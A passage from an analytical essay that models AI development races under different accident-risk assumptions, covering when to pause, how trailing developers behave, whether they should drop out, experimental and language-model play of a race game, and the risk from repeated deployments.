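Bostrom's advice about when to pause depends on when he assumes the danger arises. In his basic model, one decision-maker launches one system and all the danger from AI arrives at launch, which is a form of winner-only deployment risk. A pause just before launch therefore comes before any of the danger and adds no exposure to AI accidents. Under Gan's accident rate, much of the danger has already passed by then, and the rest keeps building up during the pause. Bostrom recognises part of this when he says the pause should be shorter if near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous.

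Bostrom's model also overstates deaths in the first years of a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate is 2.5%, three times as high, because it gives young and old the same risk of dying each year. That averages out over a lifetime but is too high for the early years. With a death rate of 0.8% and a catastrophe risk that falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when that risk reaches about 6%, rather than 19%.

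The argument also counts only people alive today. Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, for later work. If the aim is to prevent an existential catastrophe, the case for hurrying depends on the other existential risks the world faces while it waits. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe outcome equals the yearly background risk. If a year's work would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 18%, the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. Launching immediately would then make sense only if the background risk were above about 2.5% a year.

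*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that each year of delay reduces AI risk by about 1%, far more than the existential risk that nuclear war and natural hazards add in that year. Drawing on Ord's figures, it puts the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001% a year, and the natural risks at a tenth of that. Of the risks that accumulate during a delay, only one from AI systems already in use could be large enough to justify hurrying.

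Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on how anyone values the future. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret programmes, and a pause that comes too early might leave people unwilling to pause again. Hardware could also keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of that last danger. The 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40% if computing power stops growing too. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the labs would restart with four times as much, complete the takeoff in 11 months instead of 18, and run a risk of about 52%.

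## How does a developer that is behind behave under each assumption?

A developer that has fallen behind can try to catch up by cutting corners, which speeds up its progress and increases the danger it creates. How many corners it cuts depends on what it could lose by doing so. Under winner-only deployment risk, cutting corners hurts the developer only if it wins, whereas under additive hazard it can also destroy what the developer would have received by losing.

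### Three ways of working

Suppose the leader in a two-rate race has a progress rate of 4% a month. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that its work and its finished system are both safe. A trailing developer has an enmity of 0.5, so it values a safe victory by the leader half as much as its own. It can work carefully, hurriedly or recklessly.

| Way of working | Progress rate, close behind | Progress rate, far behind | Chance of catastrophe if it wins (winner-only) | Accident rate per month (additive) |
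|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hurried | 2% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Reckless | 3% | 0.3% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns describe the same degree of care. A hurried developer that was close behind would have a 20% chance (0.5/(0.5 + 2)) of causing a catastrophe if it worked alone, under either assumption.

If the trailing developer did no work, the leader would win safely and the trailing developer would get a payoff of 1 − e, or 0.5.

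Under winner-only risk, the developer wins with probability w_i and then gets 1 − q_i on average instead of 1 − e. Its gain from working is therefore

w_i × (e − q_i).

When a developer falls further behind, w_i drops by about the same proportion for every way of working, so the best way of working hardly changes. The developer has less to gain from working, but it cuts about as many corners as before.

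Under additive hazard, each month brings a chance p_i that the developer finishes, which improves its payoff by e, and a chance h_i that its work causes the catastrophe, which costs it the 1 − e it would have had from the leader's victory. The gain is

[e × p_i − (1 − e) × h_i] / (p_i + p_R + h_i),

where p_R is the leader's progress rate. When p_i shrinks and h_i doesn't, the second term dominates, and the developer does best with the lowest accident rate available.

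| | Careful | Hurried | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-only, close behind | 9.0 | **10.0** | 4.3 |
| Winner-only, far behind | 1.1 | **1.4** | 0.7 |
| Additive, close behind | 9.4 | **11.5** | 5.6 |
| Additive, far behind | **0.6** | −3.2 | −13.5 |

*Gain from working, in hundredths of the value of the developer's own safe victory. The best choice in each row is in bold.*

A developer close behind the leader hurries under both assumptions. One far behind still hurries if only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, but it is careful if every contestant's work can. In that case, hurrying would give it a 4% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe in a race that would otherwise have ended safely.

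The trailing developer is still less cautious than the leader would want, because it would lose only 0.5 in a catastrophe, while the leader would lose a victory worth 1.

### A small project and a capable laggard

The far-behind row for additive hazard assumes that the developer's progress rate falls to a tenth of what it was and its accident rate stays the same. That fits a developer with strong systems but little chance of finishing first.

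A small project with weak systems is different, because its accident rate may have fallen as well. If its accident and progress rates are both a tenth of their former level, the gains are 1.2 for careful work, 1.8 for hurried work and 1.1 for reckless work. The developer hurries again, because its choice depends on the ratio between the two rates, which hasn't changed. Hurrying also adds little risk, since the accident rate is only 0.05% a month.

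The contrast between the two assumptions is therefore about capable laggards. For a developer well behind the leader, an extra corner is worth cutting only if

extra progress × e > extra danger × (1 − e),

approximately. With an enmity of 0.5, the corner has to add more to the progress rate than it adds to the accident rate. A developer that gets little progress out of each risk it takes will rarely find such a corner.

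### When the laggard has nothing to protect

Additive hazard makes a laggard careful only if the laggard prefers a rival's safe victory to a catastrophe. The worse defeat would be for the laggard, the less it loses by risking a catastrophe. In the example, the far-behind developer's choice changes with enmity as follows.

| Enmity | Best way of working | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
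| Below 0.84 | Careful | 1% |
| 0.84 to 0.98 | Hurried | 11% |
| Above 0.98 | Reckless | 32% |

At an enmity of 1, the h_i term disappears from the numerator, so the developer that is behind is reckless under both assumptions. The risk still differs. For example, reckless work by a developer with a 7% chance of winning leads to a catastrophe in about 3% of races under winner-only risk and in 32% under additive hazard.

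A trailing developer also has less reason to be careful when the leader's work is dangerous. If the leader's work carried an accident rate of 1% a month, the leader would finish safely only 80% of the time even with no rival, and the trailing developer would value the leader's expected victory at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The effect is much the same as raising enmity to 0.6. A developer that expects the leader to cause a disaster anyway has almost no reason to be careful, even if it feels no enmity toward the leader.

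Stafford and colleagues find that enmity plays a similar role in their two-state model. A laggard that is moderately adversarial or not very capable holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Under frontier hazard, a developer that is behind has less reason to be careful than under either of the other assumptions. Its accident rate doesn't count until it takes the lead, so working fast adds no risk before then. If a developer far behind could take the lead only through a sudden breakthrough that ended the race, its gains would be 1.2 for careful work, 2.4 for hurried work and 3.5 for reckless work. It would choose reckless work, the fastest method, much as the trailing firm in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium races until it draws level.

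That result is harmless only if the assumption is exactly right. A lagging developer that believed in frontier hazard when the danger was actually additive would work recklessly and raise the probability of catastrophe in the example to 32%.

### What states do when they learn where they stand

The three-way choice above holds the leader's behaviour fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides choose, in a two-state model that extends the one by Armstrong and colleagues. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but the state with the higher performance is now more likely to win, not certain to. The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much more likely. When m is 10, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 0.3 gives 95%.

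In the basic version, only the winner's safety matters. If states learn that their capabilities are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, both cut their precautions sharply. In a fully decisive race, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, and the laggard's is (1 − e) times the leader's.

| Lead in capability (enmity 0.5) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety |
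|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This race becomes safe when the developers discover a wide gap, because the leader can take full precautions and still win. The laggard never goes above 0.5, however far behind it is.

The same thing happens in less decisive races. If the laggard's chance of winning is very small, the payoffs in the model imply that its best safety level is

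(1 − e) × the leader's safety + 1/m.

With an enmity of 0.5, a fully safe leader and an m of 10, the laggard's safety level is 0.6. It would accept a 40% chance of disaster if it won, whether its chance of winning was one in a thousand or one in a million. An extra unit of safety reduces either chance by the same proportion, so the chance of winning cancels out, as it did in the two-rate race.

Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities depends on decisiveness (m). In one of the paper's simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, open information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Weak states take the most risk when they know only their own capability, as in the 2013 model.

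Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They contrast this with the satellite race, where the Soviet Union showed its success publicly, the two sides were close, and the United States hurried to follow within four months. These cases show how the model's forces might look in practice, but they are few and were picked to illustrate it. The harm in the missile case was a larger arsenal, not an accident that strikes both sides.

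### When the loser's safety counts too

The authors then let the loser's safety affect the outcome, since a technology race often involves several risky tests before anyone succeeds. The chance of avoiding disaster becomes

γ × the winner's safety + (1 − γ) × the loser's safety,

where γ runs from 1, the basic version, down to 0.5, where both count equally.

A laggard that would have no real chance of winning even if it abandoned all precautions can benefit only from a safe victory by the leader. Its own safety now makes that outcome more likely, so it takes full precautions. In the earlier example, with γ at 0.5, its safety level rises from 0.6 to 1. The effect disappears at an enmity of 1, because the laggard then gets nothing from the leader's victory, even a safe one.

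Emery-Xu and colleagues report the same shift in the version where states know only their own capability. Once enmity is below 1, weak states put more effort into safety, and they choose the maximum if enmity and γ are both low enough.

Yet the race as a whole becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows, under all three assumptions about what states know. One reason is that each state bears less of the consequences of its own choices. When states know no one's capability, for instance, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). With an enmity of 0.9 and equal shares, this factor is 0.55, so two states that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 choose 0.44 instead. Another reason is that the riskiest states are now those with moderately high capability, which win more often than weak ones.

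The first reason depends on how the model combines the two safety levels. A weighted average divides a fixed amount of responsibility between the states, so two states with a safety level of 0.8 have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster whatever γ is. If each project could cause the disaster independently, each state's carelessness would count in full, and the chance would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The rise in total risk therefore doesn't automatically carry over to additive hazard, but the laggard's shift towards caution does, because it requires only that the loser's carelessness might spoil a rival's victory that the loser values.

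### What people do when they fall behind

A model predicts what a developer would do if the developer calculated correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paid people to play a race based on the earlier model by Han and colleagues.

Of the 471 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each player representing a company, and in every round chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved them forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units of money in the round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was in front at the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

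The danger was a private setback, in which a player who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

Participants chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions after the first round when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model.

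The findings about race position came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people imitated their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a person chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe following rounds in which both players chose Safe. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate changes sign, so those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers caution that a player's position depends on everything both players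 did earlier, so the figures are associations and not effects of being behind.

The payoffs matter at least as much for the question of how a trailing developer behaves. A participant who was sure to lose could earn 1.4 extra units per round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk to anyone. In this respect the experiment resembles winner-only risk, where carelessness has a downside only for the player who finishes first. A trailing player's preference for Unsafe is what we would expect under that assumption.

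The experiment can't test the prediction of additive hazard, because one participant's Unsafe choices could never harm the other. Making the setback shared would not be enough. In a nine-round race, the loser kept between about 5 and 17 units while the winner could expect well over 100, which corresponds to an enmity of around 0.9. At that level, the laggard in the earlier example hurries even under additive hazard. A proper test would let either player's Unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings and would also pay the loser a substantial sum, perhaps half the prize. If people behave as the additive argument predicts, participants who were far behind would choose Safe more often than those who were close.

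Real developers also differ from people playing for a few pounds over about ten rounds. Developers have staff, regulators and reputations, and they can see more of what their rivals do than a single choice per round.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the 340 people. In the first five rounds of the two-player race, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. Each model's behaviour also stayed within a narrow range, while the human players covered almost the whole range.

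The researchers extended the game to races with three to five players and recorded whether each model was leading, in the middle or last when it chose. They also gave some models a persona, a line in the instructions describing the executive's appetite for risk. GPT-5-nano's response to its position in the race depended on the persona.

| GPT-5-nano's persona | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
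|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Low appetite for risk | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Medium appetite for risk | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| High appetite for risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |

Without a persona, the model took more risks when it was behind, but with a high appetite for risk it took fewer. GPT-5.4-nano without a persona hardly responded to position, choosing Unsafe 84% of the time in the lead and 87% in last place. Players tied for the lead count as leaders, so the leading column includes every first-round choice, and differences between positions may partly reflect differences between rounds.

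It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff of a choice only 17% of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral letters, without changing the game, could change its choices. A model that tends to choose Unsafe when it is last may therefore be responding more to the wording of its instructions than to what it could lose.

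The setback in these races is also private, and only the leading player can suffer it. The results are most useful as a warning about simulations that use language models as competing developers, because changing GPT-5-nano's persona can change whether laggards or leaders cut corners.

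## Does a trailing developer reduce the danger by dropping out?

A trailing developer can also stop work for good. This might make everyone safer but leave the developer worse off, since a developer can gain from staying in a race that its presence makes more dangerous.

### The effect on everyone

In the two-rate race, the rivals cause a catastrophe with probability h_R / (h_R + p_R) if the trailing developer leaves. If it stays, it adds h_i to the accident rates and p_i to the progress rates. Under additive hazard, leaving therefore lowers the risk when

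h_i / p_i > h_R / p_R.

The developer has to bring more danger for each unit of progress than its rivals do. Under winner-only deployment risk, the chance of catastrophe is an average of the developers' q's, weighted by progress rate, so leaving lowers the risk when

q_i > q_R,

where q_R is the rivals' own weighted average.

In this illustration, which does not come from any of the papers, the rivals together have a progress rate of 10% a month and an accident rate of 2%. The trailing developer also has an accident rate of 2%, but its progress rate is only 1%. Under additive hazard, the probability of catastrophe is 4/15 (26.7%) if it stays and 2/12 (16.7%) if it leaves. If instead only the winner's system is dangerous, and every finished system carries the same one-in-six chance of disaster, the risk is 16.7% whether the developer stays or leaves.

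Frontier hazard gives a third answer, that dropping out makes the race slightly more dangerous. The trailing developer's accident rate doesn't count unless it takes the lead, but if it stays, its own breakthrough could end the race early. The risk if it stays is 2/13, or 15.4%.

The additive result assumes that the race takes longer when a developer leaves. If the rivals would have made the same discoveries just as soon, the departure does not lengthen the race, and it lowers the risk however careful the developer was.

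In the example, dropping out can still reduce the danger even if the developer's engineers and computers move to its rivals. If the rivals absorb the whole project and run it as they run their own, their progress rate rises to 11% and their accident rate to 2.2%. The ratio between the two is unchanged, so the risk stays at 16.7%. The gain is lost only if the engineers who move keep working as dangerously as before.

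### The effect on the developer

Let W be the value to the developer of its own safe victory and L the value of a rival's, with a catastrophe worth 0. In terms of enmity, L is (1 − e) × W. Under additive hazard, the two choices are worth

- staying: (p_i·W + p_R·L) / (p_i + p_R + h_i + h_R)
- leaving: p_R·L / (p_R + h_R)

Staying is better when

W/L > [p_R / (p_R + h_R)] × [(p_i + h_i) / p_i].

The first bracket is the chance that the rivals finish safely without the developer. The second is 1 divided by the developer's chance of finishing safely if it worked alone. In the example the brackets come to 0.83 and 3, so W would have to be more than 2.5 times L for staying to be the better choice. If W is 1 and L is 0.5, the developer does better to leave, because staying is worth 0.40 and leaving is worth 0.417.

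Under winner-only risk, staying is better when

(1 − q_i)·W > (1 − q_R)·L.

The choice between staying and leaving does not depend on the progress rates. A developer that wins replaces a rival that would otherwise have won, so it only needs to compare its own victory with the rival's. Its chance of winning affects how much it gains or loses by staying, but not which choice is better. In the example, staying yields 0.455 and leaving yields 0.417.

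The next table keeps the trailing developer's accident rate at 2% and changes only its progress rate.

| Progress rate per month | Risk if it stays (additive) | Payoff if it stays (additive) | Payoff if it stays (winner-only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.7% | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 5% | 21.1% | 0.526 | 0.556 |
| 2% | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.486 |
| 1% | 26.7% | 0.400 | 0.455 |
| 0.1% | 28.4% | 0.362 | 0.421 |

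*Leaving always gives a risk of 16.7% and a payoff of 0.417.*

Under winner-only risk, the trailing developer stays in the race even when its progress rate is 0.1%. Under additive hazard, it drops out once its rate falls below about 1.4%, but everyone else would be safer if it dropped out at any rate below 10%. Between 1.4% and 10%, it stays for its own benefit at the others' expense.

Enmity creates the gap between when a developer drops out and when dropping out would lower the risk. If the developer valued a rival's safe victory as highly as its own, W/L would be 1, and it would drop out exactly when doing so lowered the risk. This is true whether the risk comes from the winner's deployment or from every contestant's work.

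One feature of the example, the choice of q_i, makes leaving look more natural under additive hazard than it may be in practice. A slow developer with a 2% accident rate would have a two-thirds chance of causing a catastrophe if it worked alone. If its finished system carried the same risk, the developer would also leave under the winner-only assumption, since a one-third chance of a safe victory is worth less to it than 0.417. The two assumptions disagree about a slow developer whose finished system would be as safe as anyone's. Under additive hazard, slowness alone makes that developer dangerous, because its project adds risk while making little progress.

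The other feature is that L, the value of a rival's victory, is the same whether the developer stays or leaves. A company that stays and loses may still have customers and a product, while a company that leaves may have neither. In the example, leaving is no longer worthwhile if it cuts L from 0.5 to below 0.48. A small reward for leaving can have the opposite effect. In the table, a developer with a progress rate of 2% stays, but it would leave if leaving raised L from 0.5 to 0.53, and the risk would then fall from 25% to 16.7%.

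### What the rivals do next

The calculations so far hold the rivals' behaviour fixed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only the winner's system is dangerous, an exit reduces the danger only by changing how the rivals behave.

In the three-team example, with capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 80%. If the third team drops out, nothing changes. If the second team drops out, the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so the leader can take full precautions and the danger disappears. Dropping out also raises the second team's own payoff from 0.1 to 0.5.

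The second team nevertheless has trouble dropping out. Once the leader has slowed down to take full precautions, the second team could return, overtake it and earn almost 0.9. The leader therefore has no reason to become more careful unless it knows that the second team cannot come back, and a promise to stop does not guarantee that.

The model's formula also implies that the leader's exit would help. The second team would then lead the third by 0.4, choose a safety level of 0.8 and reduce the chance of disaster to 20%. Either front-runner's exit makes this race safer because it ends the close contest that made both reckless.

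A firm can respond similarly under frontier hazard, because it has less to gain from going on if its rival stopped early. In the example from *Racing to Ruin* with a ceiling of 3.5 and a 78% probability of disaster, suppose one firm drops out at a technology level of 1. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the other firm then stops at about 2.3, and the probability of disaster falls to about 54%.

Whether a firm would choose to do this depends on how strongly market shares respond to a technological lead. When the response is moderate, as in that example, both firms continue to the ceiling. When it is steep, Fudenberg and Koh find that one firm stops early and the other stops later, still short of the ceiling.

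### One lab slows down and the others don't

Gan calculates what happens when one of three equal labs slows down and the other two respond. The racing labs begin with 50% of their computing power in capability research and a 75% probability of catastrophe.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its rivals | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopted that share |
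|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row is close to the case of dropping out, because a lab with 0.06% of its computing power in research adds almost no hazard. Its restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Most of that reduction comes from removing the hazard of the lab's own work. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowdown accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. Without additive hazard, the other 14 points would disappear.

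When one of the three labs withdraws, each of the other two has about a one-half chance of winning the main prize instead of one-third. They slow down because another month's head start is worth slightly less to a lab that already expects to get more. By Gan's formula, the gain from arriving a month earlier falls from 2.75% of the lab's expected payoff to 2.5%.

Gan shows that when one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too only if the prize is large enough compared with what every lab keeps regardless of who wins. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times as large. Below that threshold, the rivals speed up. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly at the threshold, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

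The paper's payoff formula implies that slowing to 0.06% reduces the restrained lab's expected payoff by about a fifth and roughly doubles each rival's. The rivals gain because they are more likely both to survive and to win. If all three labs slowed down together, each would get more than three times what it gets from racing.

The rivals gain much more from one lab's withdrawal than that lab loses, so in principle they could pay it to withdraw and all three would be better off.

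### Rewarding a laggard for staying out

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies such a bargain between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees a similar arrangement for nuclear technology.

In each period, a state can do research at a cost of 1. Research may bring a discovery, and it may also cause a failure that harms both states. Failures by the two states are independent, so each state's research adds to the danger, but the states survive every failure, so none is a final catastrophe. Every discovery brings an immediate benefit. At some unknown point, a discovery brings "transformative AI", which gives the first state to reach it a lasting gain and the other a lasting loss.

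Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both go back to racing permanently. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets new technology at the same average speed as it would through its own research, and saves the cost of that research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one state is experimenting.

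The pact needs both states to prefer it to a race. In the draft's main numerical example, this depends on how many discoveries the laggard is behind:

- If it is one behind, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- If it is two behind, both accept.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because the laggard is no longer a threat worth paying off.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It depends on high stakes. When they lower the per-period loss for coming second from 4 to 1, the leader prefers to race at every gap, and no pact is possible.

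A laggard may also leave without a reward when individual discoveries bring little benefit of their own. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. In the main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone. Under the model's payoffs, a laggard with no hope of winning would give up only if that figure were below about 0.33. Above that, it continues for the sake of the discoveries, even though each project adds to the number of failures.

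That gives a trailing developer a reason to stay in the race. The two-rate example has no such reason, because nobody earns anything until the race is over. An AI company that sells its current systems is closer to the state in this model, and it may continue for the revenue even after giving up hope of being first.

The leader could pay the laggard to stop racing instead of sharing technology with it, and for some parameter values only payments work. But payments often fail because the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. Once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would resume racing before then, so the leader would stop paying even sooner, and by the same reasoning the bargain fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume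 the race if the leader cheats.

The pact can hold even when monitoring is poor. In one extension, the leader detects the laggard's secret research only if that research causes a failure. For some parameter values the laggard still complies, because secret research costs money and the leader's discoveries arrive anyway.

The draft's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade, but there are only nine today. Stafford and Trager argue that the offer of civilian technology was essential to the agreement, but also report that a historian of the treaty disputes this and that some studies link civilian assistance to a higher chance that a state will seek weapons.

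That last finding points to a weakness in the pact as a way to reduce danger. In the model, technology that the leader has already tested carries no risk in the laggard's hands. If using strong systems is dangerous, as it is in Gan's model, giving them to a second state adds a new source of danger. The pact would work better with discoveries that are useful but safe, such as medical applications or methods for controlling AI systems.

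### Should a careful developer stay in?

A developer that takes more precautions than its rivals can argue that leaving would only hand the race to less careful ones. The two exit conditions show when this argument is right. Suppose the rivals are as before and the developer is half as dangerous. Either its accident rate is 1% a month, against their combined 2%, or its finished system has a one-in-twelve chance of causing a disaster, against one in six for theirs.

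| Careful developer's progress rate | Risk under additive hazard | Risk under winner-only deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| 2% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| 1% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| It drops out | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Under winner-only risk, a developer that is safer than its rivals reduces the danger by staying in the race, however far behind it is. Under additive hazard, a developer with half its rivals' accident rate must also have at least half their progress rate to avoid adding to the danger. If it is slower than that, dropping out would make the race safer.

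Even under winner-only risk, a careful developer far behind reduces the danger only a little by staying. With a progress rate of 1%, staying lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, and that benefit disappears if the added competitive pressure raises the rivals' chance of disaster from 16.7% to 17.5%. With a progress rate of 10%, the rivals' chance would have to rise to 25% to cancel the benefit. The case for staying is therefore strongest for a careful developer near the front, although in the 2013 model competitive pressure also does the most harm when the contest at the front is close.

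Any developer can also make this argument, even if it is wrong about how careful it is. Developers cannot all be safer than their average rival, though each may believe it is, as in Tan's "saviour premium".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in Davos in January 2026. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), he said that "we" cannot slow down because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace. In the two-rate race, a similar pace isn't enough to make stopping harmful, because removing one of several identical developers doesn't change the risk. The argument works only if the adversary is also less careful. Stopping can then raise the risk a lot. In the first example, the risk would rise from 26.7% to 66.7% if the fast developers stopped and only the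 slow one kept working.

New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the question Hassabis answered that month, which was about a joint pause. In his answer, which Amodei endorsed, he said nothing in favour of one company dropping out alone.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes the two executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. Their remarks also fit a different situation, in which each would willingly stop once it was sure of the others. Take two equal developers with progress rates of 10% and accident rates of 2%, and W and L as before. Racing is worth 0.625 to each, continuing after the other has stopped is worth 0.833, and stopping alone is worth 0.417. What matters is how much each values a world in which both have stopped:

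- Below 0.625, both would rather race.
- Between 0.625 and 0.833, both prefer a joint stop, but each would break it. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- Above 0.833, neither would break it, so each needs only to see that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as saying that an enforceable agreement is very hard to have, which suggests that he has the middle range in mind. A more dangerous technology widens the last range, because continuing alone is then worth less.

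Under additive hazard, a trailing developer might be more willing than the leaders to keep to a joint stop. The slow developer in the first example gets only 0.333 from carrying on alone, because it would probably cause a catastrophe before it finished. If the only danger came from its finished system, with the same one-in-six chance of catastrophe as everyone else's, carrying on alone would be worth 0.833. Leaders therefore have more reason to fear that laggards would exploit a pause under winner-only risk.

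Some developers may prefer a compromise, such as promising to pause only while they have a large lead. This protects the developer, since it pauses only when it can do so without losing the race. Under winner-only risk, the promise also makes sense if the developer is careful, because it can spend the pause on safety and still win. Under additive hazard, the same rule keeps the developer working when it trails, which is when its work is likely to add the most danger for the least progress.

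By September 2026, the four biggest labs had publicly endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours on a single Saturday, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Homeland Security Newswire's commentary *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* predicts that companies will remain reluctant to hold back their models for fear of losing ground. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge on speed has the same problem, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

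One lab's short pause is a weak test of that prediction. In Gan's main example, arriving half a month late lowers the one-third chance of winning that each of three equal labs has by less than one percentage point. A lab can accept that loss without any change in its incentives, and its rivals have no reason to slow down in response. A pause of many months would be a better test, because the lab would give up a substantial part of its chance of winning and its rivals would have to decide what to do with their lead.

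## What if the runners-up deploy their systems too?

A developer that loses the race can still finish and deploy its system, but models that count only the risk from the winner's deployment leave this out. If each deployment carries an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, five deployments carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The total depends heavily on whether later systems are safer than the first.

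| Number of deployments | Every system carries a 10% risk | Each system carries half the risk of the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% |

If the risk per system stays the same, a catastrophe becomes almost certain after enough deployments. If the risk halves with each deployment, the total risk never gets much above 19%.

Later systems may be no safer than the first, since they may be more powerful and their developers may have cut more corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the first AGI might do no great harm while a later, stronger system has dangerous goals. The arithmetic therefore also applies to a single developer that keeps replacing its own system. A safe first deployment could also make the next ones riskier. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence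 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that apparent success could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

### Trying now or waiting to learn

In Stafford and colleagues' model, several attempts to use a technology can follow one another, and each of the two states can wait until it understands the technology better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

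In each period, a state either waits or tries to use the technology, for instance by fielding a new weapon. It can try the most capable version it knows how to build or a less capable one that it understands better. Below level 3, an attempt can succeed, cause a disaster that harms both states, or have no effect. A more capable version is more likely to succeed, but a version below the limit of a state's knowledge is less likely to cause a disaster. The state that tries the more capable version goes first, and its rival gets a turn only if that attempt has no effect. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

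The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. This is the usual enmity scale moved down by 1. If nobody ever succeeds, each state's payoff is between the winner's and the loser's.

A short calculation shows when a laggard gambles. Let a be the chance that an attempt with the basic, level-1 version has any effect, good or bad, and let δ be the chance that it causes a disaster. A laggard that expects to lose has a payoff of −e. Trying improves this by e with probability a − δ and worsens it by 1 − e with probability δ, so the average gain is

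e(a − δ) − (1 − e)δ = e·a − δ.

The laggard tries if e·a is greater than δ. Two level states each expect to lose only half the time, so they try if e·a is greater than 2δ. But their δ is much smaller, because by then they understand the basic version better.

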